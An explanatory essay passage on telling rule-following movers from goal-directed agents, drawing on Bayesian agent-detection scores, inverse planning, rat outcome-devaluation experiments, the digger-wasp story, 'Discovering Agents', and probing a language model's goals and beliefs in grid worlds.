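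A goal description can predict the path less well than a rule does without being false. Someone could combine the two and say that the triangle wants to stay beside the wall and has a habit of going clockwise. The person feeling along a wall in the dark for the light switch has a goal too, even if a rule predicts the route better.

### The price of a specific goal

The comparison that puts "go round clockwise" far ahead of the rule is unfair, because the observer named this goal in advance, whereas the device mixture had to learn its table from scratch. If the observer also names the turn-when-blocked rule in advance, with a single unknown error rate, the rule allows exactly one move at each step and scores ln 25 = 3.22 after one lap and ln 49 = 3.89 after two. The rule and the goal are then level, and stay level however many laps the triangle completes.

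To separate the rule from the goal, the observer has to add a penalty to each for being selected from among its competitors. The rule's penalty is fairly easy to calculate. The laps use eight entries of the table, and each could contain any of four moves, which makes 65,536 combinations. Selecting the right one adds ln 65,536 = 11.09 nats and brings the rule's total after one lap to 14.31.

There is no comparable table of goals. If the observer thinks that "go round clockwise" was one of 1,000 equally likely goals, its penalty is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats and the goal scores better than the rule. With a million goals, the penalty rises to 13.82 nats and the rule scores better. The two score equally at 65,536 goals, and the observer cannot work out from the triangle's path how many goals there should be.

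A goal as specific as the rule just restates the rule, so only their prior probabilities can favor one over the other. McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal, so such a goal always exists.

The rule's score depends on a choice of vocabulary as well. Orseau and colleagues' table uses compass directions, so the mixture has to learn "after moving up, go right" and "after moving right, go down" as unrelated facts. Suppose that the table instead has only two contexts, wall ahead and free cell ahead, and that the moves are ahead, right, back and left. The triangle is in the first context four times on each lap and in the second context twenty times, and the score is

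ln 35 + ln 1,771 = 11.03

after one lap and 14.53 after two. On this version, the rule is well ahead of "keep moving beside the wall" by the end of the first lap. The observer who was 86% confident of a goal had been using a clumsy way to write down rules.

### A map at no charge

The goals have another advantage because the agent model is given a map with no penalty to its score. Orseau and colleagues' program uses the layout of the whole room and the positions of the balloons to find the best moves, whereas the device responds only to its last move and the cell in front of it.

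Counting the information needed to specify the map could easily have changed a verdict. The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon counted as an agent by 6.85 nats. Specifying a map with just ten cells that could each be wall or floor takes 10 ln 2 = 6.93 nats, which would cancel that lead.

Whether to count the map against the goal description depends on what the observer wants to know. Someone who can see the whole room and only wants to predict the next move needs no extra information to use the map. But a goal description also attributes beliefs to the triangle, so an observer who uses the map to predict its moves in effect assumes that it knows the room's layout, which is a large claim about something that senses one cell at a time. "Keep moving beside the wall" has the same problem, because it assumes that the triangle can tell there is a wall at its side.

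Giving the device the same information wouldn't necessarily have helped it. If its table had an entry for every cell in the room, no context would repeat on a direct route to a balloon, because the triangle enters each cell only once. The mixture's predictions would all be guesses. Unlike a table learned from the path, a goal can predict a move in a cell the triangle has never entered. The agent's lead in the magenta case partly reflects this real advantage.

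### Priors over every rule and every goal

A natural way to avoid an arbitrary list is to include everything. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this with a prior named after Ray Solomonoff, in which each computer program for a device has the weight

2^(−ℓ),

where ℓ is the length of the program in bits. Short programs get more weight, and every computable rule gets some. If one of these programs describes the system correctly, the whole mixture will never fall more than ℓ bits behind it. For a rule that takes 100 bits to write down, this means a cost of at most 69 nats in total, however long the path. "Keep moving beside the wall" costs one bit per move, so it would fall behind such a rule after about a hundred moves.

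But the devices now include planners. A program can contain a goal, a map and a procedure for working out the best move, and it still counts as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Orseau and colleagues point out that, however purposeful a system looks, describing it as a device therefore never has to take much longer than describing it as an agent. The difference is at most the fixed length of an "interpreter", a program that turns descriptions of agents into behaviour. If the device description did better, that would also mean much less, because the program might be like Wei Dai's robot, which shoots blue things because of what it predicts each shot will do.

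Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest the *speed prior*, which also takes into account how long a program has to run, so a device that plans would be penalized for the time its planning takes. However, the agent side of the comparison plans with the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of each move from the value of the situations it leads to, and the scoring doesn't count the time this calculation takes. They notice that this could cause the opposite error. If any device can be written as an agent and agents aren't penalized for computation, everything may look like an agent.

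Their remedy is to "take away something from agents", for example by giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). In the empty room, this would break the tie between the turn-when-blocked rule and the goal that restates it. If both take about the same number of bits to write down and neither needs much computation, the rule gets more weight because the goal's length counts twice. But they stipulate the factor of two as one possible correction, and a different factor would classify some systems differently.

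### Whose probability it is

Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they intend the probability to be subjective and to take into account the observer's biases and background knowledge. They add that the prior could depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power. In support, they cite *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011), which found that when people work out what someone intends, their prior expectations interact with what they see of the movement, to a degree that depends on the kind of intention.

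This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the prior decides the result, but it limits what we can conclude from the scores. If the probability is relative to an observer who has four balloons in mind as possible goals, so is the verdict that the wall-following triangle is a device. An observer who considers other goals or writes rules differently may reach a different verdict from the same path without making a mistake.

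The use of Bayes' rule raises a deeper difficulty. The formula treats "device" and "agent" as rival hypotheses, only one of which can be true, yet Orseau and colleagues begin their conclusion by saying that every physical system can be described as either. Simon McGregor, who worked on that paper, later took a different view with other colleagues. They insist that describing behaviour mechanically and describing it in terms of goals and beliefs are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not "two competing hypotheses".

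If they are right, a probability of 0.99 that the triangle is a device can't mean that it is almost certainly not an agent. The scores can still rank the two descriptions as predictors, since ranking them only requires that both assign probabilities to the same moves. An observer who wants to predict the triangle's moves should use the rule. Concluding that the triangle has no goal requires a further argument, such as the eliminative one.

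### How people infer goals from a path

Orseau and colleagues note that it would be informative to compare their scores with human judgements. Baker and colleagues had already made such a comparison for the goal side. Their method, *inverse planning*, starts from the assumption that an agent tends to take efficient routes to its goal, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the route:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

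In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three lettered goals and a wall in the middle, which had a gap in some versions. The animation paused along the way, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, they lowered their ratings for the goal that the gap led to directly. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the model that allowed changes of goal and 0.82 with a model that had a single fixed goal.

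Baker and colleagues also tested a simple rule for predicting the observers' judgements: the dot's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. The rule ignores everything except the last move, yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those judgements. On most trials, it fitted them about as well as careful inference did. The two differed mainly when the last move was ambiguous but the earlier path wasn't, and in those cases people took the earlier path into account.

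The difference was a little larger in a second experiment, where another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model with changing goals and 0.91 for the rule. The difference was much larger in a third experiment, where 23 people watched up to four paths and predicted the mover's route from a new starting place. If the earlier paths had all detoured through the same spot, people expected the next one to do so too. A model that allowed for a goal along the way to the final one had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.54 for a version of the last-move rule extended to this task.

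That experiment also bears on the clockwise goal. Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and that adding stops to a goal can make it fit a path as closely as one likes. "Go round clockwise" is close to a list of 24 such stops. In their model, a complicated goal starts with a lower probability and must predict the path better to make up for this, as with the penalty for picking one goal out of many. People seem to reason similarly. They inferred an extra stop when the detour was long or recurred from different starting places, but not when an obstacle or a small random deviation could explain it.

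However, these experiments tested which goal people attribute, not whether they attribute one. The instructions described the movers as intelligent aliens, so participants never had to consider that a dot might just be turning right at walls. Baker and colleagues left the question of whether people attribute a goal to later work, but sketched a model with an extra level that would first decide whether movement was intentional, inanimate, or animate but unintentional. In *Mental inference*, Burger and Jara-Ettinger modelled a related judgement, about what a moving figure is able to represent, and found that people can make it accurately after watching a few seconds of animation. By contrast, the goal of staying beside the wall was still ahead of the rule after a full lap of the empty room, so an observer who stopped watching then would have chosen the goal, even though the rule does better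 in the end.

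## Tests that separate a rule from a goal

After the first lap, the evidence slightly favored the goal "keep moving beside the wall" over the turn-when-blocked rule. An observer who can change the room could test the two without waiting for a second lap. Adding a block of wall that juts into the room would separate them within a few moves, because the rule takes the triangle away from the wall where the block ends. Creed and Miller used convex walls in much the same way with cockroaches.

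A rule connects an action to the sensor readings that come before it, while a goal connects it to the result that comes after. In a room that never changes, the same readings always go with the same actions and results, so an observer can't tell whether a rule or a goal explains the behaviour. To tell them apart, an experimenter can change the room so that the usual action no longer has its usual result, or change the mover's body, as when moving the Didabots' sensors to the front stopped the heaps from forming. The experimenter can also leave the room and body unchanged and change how good the result is for the mover.

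### Three movers and a piece of food

*Levels of Agency Demo* (2024), an interactive web page, shows three movers, each with a piece of food to reach. At every step, a mover receives its own position and the food's position, and chooses up, down, left or right. In the first scene, all three go to the food in the same way. The visitor can then move the food, and the first mover misses it because its whole program is `return "right"`. The other two still reach the food, and they behave differently only when the visitor draws a wall in the way. The second mover heads for the food without accounting for the wall, while the third plans a route around it.

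Moving the food tests whether a mover's actions depend on where the food is, and the second mover passes. The wall tests whether it can plan. A mover can fail the second test and still have a goal, just as a hungry dog that scrabbles at a fence instead of going round by the gate still wants its dinner. The page conflates the two tests when it concludes that the third mover has much more agency than the second.

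Neither test shows whether the food matters to the mover as food. A program that reduces its distance to anything green would approach green poison just as reliably.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have run that last test on rats since about 1980, under the name *outcome devaluation*. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), Adams and Dickinson published the first successful version in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For some of them, the experimenters then paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets than a second group, whose pellets and illness had come at separate times. When both groups went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing,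 the first group also pressed less.

A rule like "when the lever is there, press it" predicts no difference between the groups, because pressing had never brought either group a pellet it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

The lever must deliver no food during the test. In the doctoral thesis *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, Nelson (2006) explains that the test then measures what the rat already knows. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now had a nasty result, and a plain rule would weaken too. Adams and Dickinson also gave their rats a second food that came whether or not they pressed. Spoiling the food the rats had worked for reduced pressing more than spoiling the free food did, so general illness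 can't explain the result.

A rat may also keep pressing because it hasn't yet found out that the food has changed. Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single pairing with illness, rats cut down on lever pressing only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Rescorla found a reduction without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues think whether rats need the second taste depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Eight became ill straight away and eight only after six hours, which was too late to put them off the sucrose. In a test the next day, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less often than the others did, but not the first action. A further experiment showed that tasting the sucrose again reduced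 the first action too.

### How long an action stays goal-directed

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. When Adams then made the food unappealing, only the 100-reward rats pressed less. The usual explanation is that pressing starts as a way to get food and becomes a *habit*, a response that the lever triggers regardless of what the food is now worth to the rat. Nelson gives the example of someone who enters a dark room and flicks the light switch even though it is broken.

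If this is right, a movement can start as the pursuit of a goal and gradually become something close to a reactive policy, without any change that someone watching the lever would notice. One animal can also show both kinds of control. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, long training made mice's lever pressing insensitive to the value of the reward, but their licking and checking for food stayed sensitive to it.

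The amount of training this takes is much less certain. Nelson reports that in 1980 Adams found no effect of devaluation after only five days of training. Those rats pressed less once the lever delivered pellets again, which shows that they did dislike them. But *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressed less for alcohol if they had just had free access to it, both after 50 sessions of pressing for alcohol and after at least 100. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that heavily trained rats stayed sensitive to devaluation if they had been choosing between two actions with different rewards. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that attempts to replicate the effect of overtraining in animals have not always succeeded.

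The effect has been even harder to find in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, using snacks as rewards. After eating one of the snacks until they were full, people with three days of training kept pressing for it, while those with one day cut back. Later attempts to repeat this failed, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures.

Two of the teams that failed noticed that many of their participants kept pressing after only one day of training, and suggested that the task creates habits very fast. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that these people still wanted the snack, because they knew they could save it for later and didn't have to eat it during the test. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money, and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of their 107 participants,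 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training made no difference. Most people stopped working for the loss, and those who carried on had more often misunderstood the instructions.

An experimenter who devalues the wrong goal can mistake goal-directed behaviour for habit, whatever the reward. A participant who is saving food for later, for example, looks exactly like one with a habit. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companion test, in which responding prevents the reward, has not done better with people. Tests that use time pressure have had more success. People who have to answer very quickly show habits that disappear when the same people have longer to prepare.

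These doubts are mostly about when a goal stops controlling an action. They don't undermine the 1981 result. If a rat presses a lever less after the food it used to earn has been devalued, and the lever delivers no food during the test, the rat must be using what it knows about the food.

### Spoiling the wall

The equivalent test for a wall-follower is to make walls harmful. An experimenter could let cockroaches get used to an arena, then move them to a different box where touching the same wall material exposes them to mild heat, and keep them there until they avoid the material when given a choice. The experimenter would then return them to the first arena, where the walls are harmless. A cockroach that had followed the wall because it wanted contact should keep its distance from the start, while one whose antennae simply steer its legs should run along the wall as before.

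The test needs a control group that receives the same heat away from any wall. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues found that heat and electric shocks made flies stay closer to the wall, so the heat could increase wall-following even while making the wall a worse place to be.

A control group doesn't solve the other problem, which is that the wall is both the cue and the outcome. The lever never hurt the rats, but here the experimenter attaches the harm to the wall, which also triggers the turn. A cockroach might leave the wall because it has learned a new rule, "at a wall, turn away", without any thought of what following the wall achieves. Something similar may have happened with the rats' second action, which Balleine and colleagues attribute to a direct association with the reward.

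A better test would be to spoil something the wall leads to, such as a dark shelter at the end of it. The experimenter could also open the shelter only to animals that stay away from the wall, so that following the wall keeps an animal out.

| Change | If wall-following continues | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| Walls have become harmful elsewhere | Contact was not the aim, or the animal treats these as different walls | Contact had some value, or the animal has a new response to walls |
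| The shelter has become unpleasant | It is a habit or a fixed rule, or it serves some other aim | The animal followed the wall partly to reach the shelter |
| The shelter opens only away from the wall | What it achieves makes no difference, or the animal has had too little time to learn | What it achieves does matter, at least over time |

The second row gives the clearest evidence, provided the shelter is missing during the test, as the pellets were for the rats. The triangle's behaviour would not change in any of the three cases, because its program has no input for harm and keeps no record of where a wall has led.

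### The wasp and the cricket

A famous story about a digger wasp seems to make such careful experimental designs unnecessary. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the version Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp's Latin name, for mindless behaviour that looks clever.

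*The Sphex story* (Keijzer 2013) traces Wooldridge's anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's cricket forty times and reported the result in 1879. A few lines later, Fabre describes another colony, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on a related wasp, which gave up the inspection after four moves on each of two days and after seven on another. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

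Later results were just as mixed. Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from one species, while Teschner got no more than three or four from a closely related one. In the largest test that Keijzer found, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places near the burrow. Twelve wasps inspected the burrow again all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

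Even the twelve may not have been stuck in a pointless routine. Some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they come out facing the prey, which makes the "inspection" part of how they drag it in. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can jam in the tunnel. A sensible wasp might therefore behave the same way as one following a fixed routine. Breaking out of the routine doesn't prove that a wasp aimed to store food either, since "inspect, but not more than about five times" is also a rule.

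In other experiments, Baerends studied how wasps of one species look after several nests at once. A wasp visits each nest without prey, and the state of the larva and its food store on that visit affects how many caterpillars she brings later that day and even the next day. This delayed effect rules out a reactive policy, but not a rule with memory.

Keijzer suggests that the story spreads so well because people automatically sort things into agents and non-agents, and moving the cricket seems to shift the wasp in their minds from agent to non-agent. The words "when there is a wall in front, turn right" may likewise lead someone watching the triangle to stop seeing it as an agent.

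### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of test into a definition. A system counts as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise Orseau, McGill and Legg's method, which considers only what a system actually does and so might mistake an accidental success for the work of an agent.

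Their example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the cheese moves, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if the cheese stays where it was but the mouse now slips three times out of four, because a mouse that sets off to the left will usually slide right. A mouse that learns of either change and switches sides is an agent by this definition. One that goes right regardless is not, although it did as well as possible on the original floor.

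The same method can show what the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. This step could also distinguish animals that follow walls to reach a shelter from animals that are drawn to the wall itself.

The mouse needs some way to learn about the change, for instance over repeated trials, because a surprise in the middle of one run can't show whether it is following a rule or pursuing a goal. For the same reason, it matters whether Balleine and Dickinson's rats had tasted the sucrose again.

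We can apply the definition to the turn-when-blocked rule by swapping the effects of two of the triangle's moves, so that choosing "right" pushes it left and choosing "left" pushes it right. Its sensor still reads the cell in the direction it last chose. From the bottom left corner of an empty room, the triangle goes up to the top wall and chooses "right". The swap pushes it against the left wall, so it stays where it is. The cell to its right is still free, so it keeps choosing "right" forever. The triangle responds to walls, but its way of responding never changes, so the running program is not an agent.

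Kenton and colleagues likewise deny agency to an existing thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room, and to most programs trained by reinforcement learning once training has ended. They attribute agency to the thermostat together with its creation process, and to the training process that produced the program. By the same reasoning, the triangle's program counts as an agent only together with its programmer.

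Whether an animal passes also depends on how long the experimenter waits. Adams's 1980 rats failed to adapt in the test without pellets, where they kept pressing the lever, but passed once the lever delivered the spoiled pellets again.

The definition can also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose the triangle's program had one more line, which swapped left and right from then on if a step did not change its position. The triangle would then free itself from the corner and carry on round the room. It would have adapted its policy because its actions had a different effect, but few people would say it had gained a desire. A defender of the definition could answer that the triangle copes with only this one change, whereas the mouse copes with the ice and the cheese. That seems right, but it makes agency depend on how many changes a system can handle. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method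 finds exactly the right agents, but their proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to all such changes, which no animal does.

### A language model in a grid world

A mover can also fail a test because it is mistaken about its surroundings, and its behaviour alone may not reveal this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined behavioural tests with a search for the mover's beliefs. The mover was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. It received the complete floor plan of a grid world as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

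On open floor, all of the model's moves followed a shortest route, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% did. Arghal and colleagues then mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant change in performance. This is evidence against the model using any rule that favours particular directions.

Arghal and colleagues also put a key in some grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it is a little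 like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever after the lever has stopped being useful.

Arghal and colleagues looked for beliefs by training *probes*, small separate networks that predict the contents of each cell from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of cells correctly. They placed the mover and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but did poorly on walls. The researchers then treated the decoded grid as the model's map and worked out which moves would have been best if that map had been accurate. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal.

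That is a useful way to separate error from aimlessness, but the figure calls for some caution because some wrong moves would match the map by chance. There are only four moves, and often two are equally good. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than the decoded one, so the probes must have missed information the model was using.

Probes were also trained on its plans, and they correctly predicted the next move 66.5% of the time from its activity just before it answered. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The best result for the first five moves together was 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

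None of this shows that the map or the plan controls the moves. Alexander's robot had a module that understood holograms perfectly but had no influence on the laser. Arghal and colleagues tested for control by replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the mover or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. They leave open whether the map or the plan causes the moves.

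### Rules written to pass the tests

Whatever a mover does in these tests, someone can write a rule for it afterwards, as with the triangle's extra line and the wasp that inspects about five times. Any finite series of tests has a finite list of correct responses, and a table can contain them all. Block's conversation machine stores such a table for an hour of talk. So passing more tests cannot prove that a mover isn't looking up its moves.

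The usual reply is that the table's size counts against it. The third mover in the web demonstration needs only a short program to search for a route. Suppose that its room is seven cells by seven. There are 49 × 48 = 2,352 ways to place the mover and the food, and each of the other 47 cells may be wall or floor. A table with an entry for every case would need

2,352 × 2⁴⁷ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁷

entries, far more than an insect's brain could hold. Under the prior that Orseau and colleagues discuss, every additional bit also halves the weight of a description.

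A critic can save space by listing only the cases already tested, but the table then does not predict the move in a new case. If the critic fills each missing entry by guessing among four moves, and the planner predicts the correct move each time, ten new cases favour the planner by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The critic could instead write a short program that works out the missing entries from the positions of the walls and the food, but that program would be a planner and would contain the goal of reaching the food.

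The length of a rule table is evidence about whether a mover that nobody has opened probably contains one. If someone opens the mover and finds the table, its length is no longer a reason to doubt that it is there. Length also hardly matters when the mover has few options. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a system only ever makes one yes-or-no choice, its policy is already so short that describing it in terms of a goal could not make it shorter.

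The same is true of the wasp that stops inspecting after a few tries, since a limit on repetitions adds almost nothing to the rule. The behaviour of another of Teschner's wasps is harder to cover with such a small addition. This wasp was working on a steep slope, and six times her caterpillar slid away before she could turn round and grab it. The seventh time, she took hold of it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs while she turned. A rule would have to be extended to include that manoeuvre, whereas "she is trying to get the caterpillar in" already covers it, although this is also an anecdote about a single wasp.
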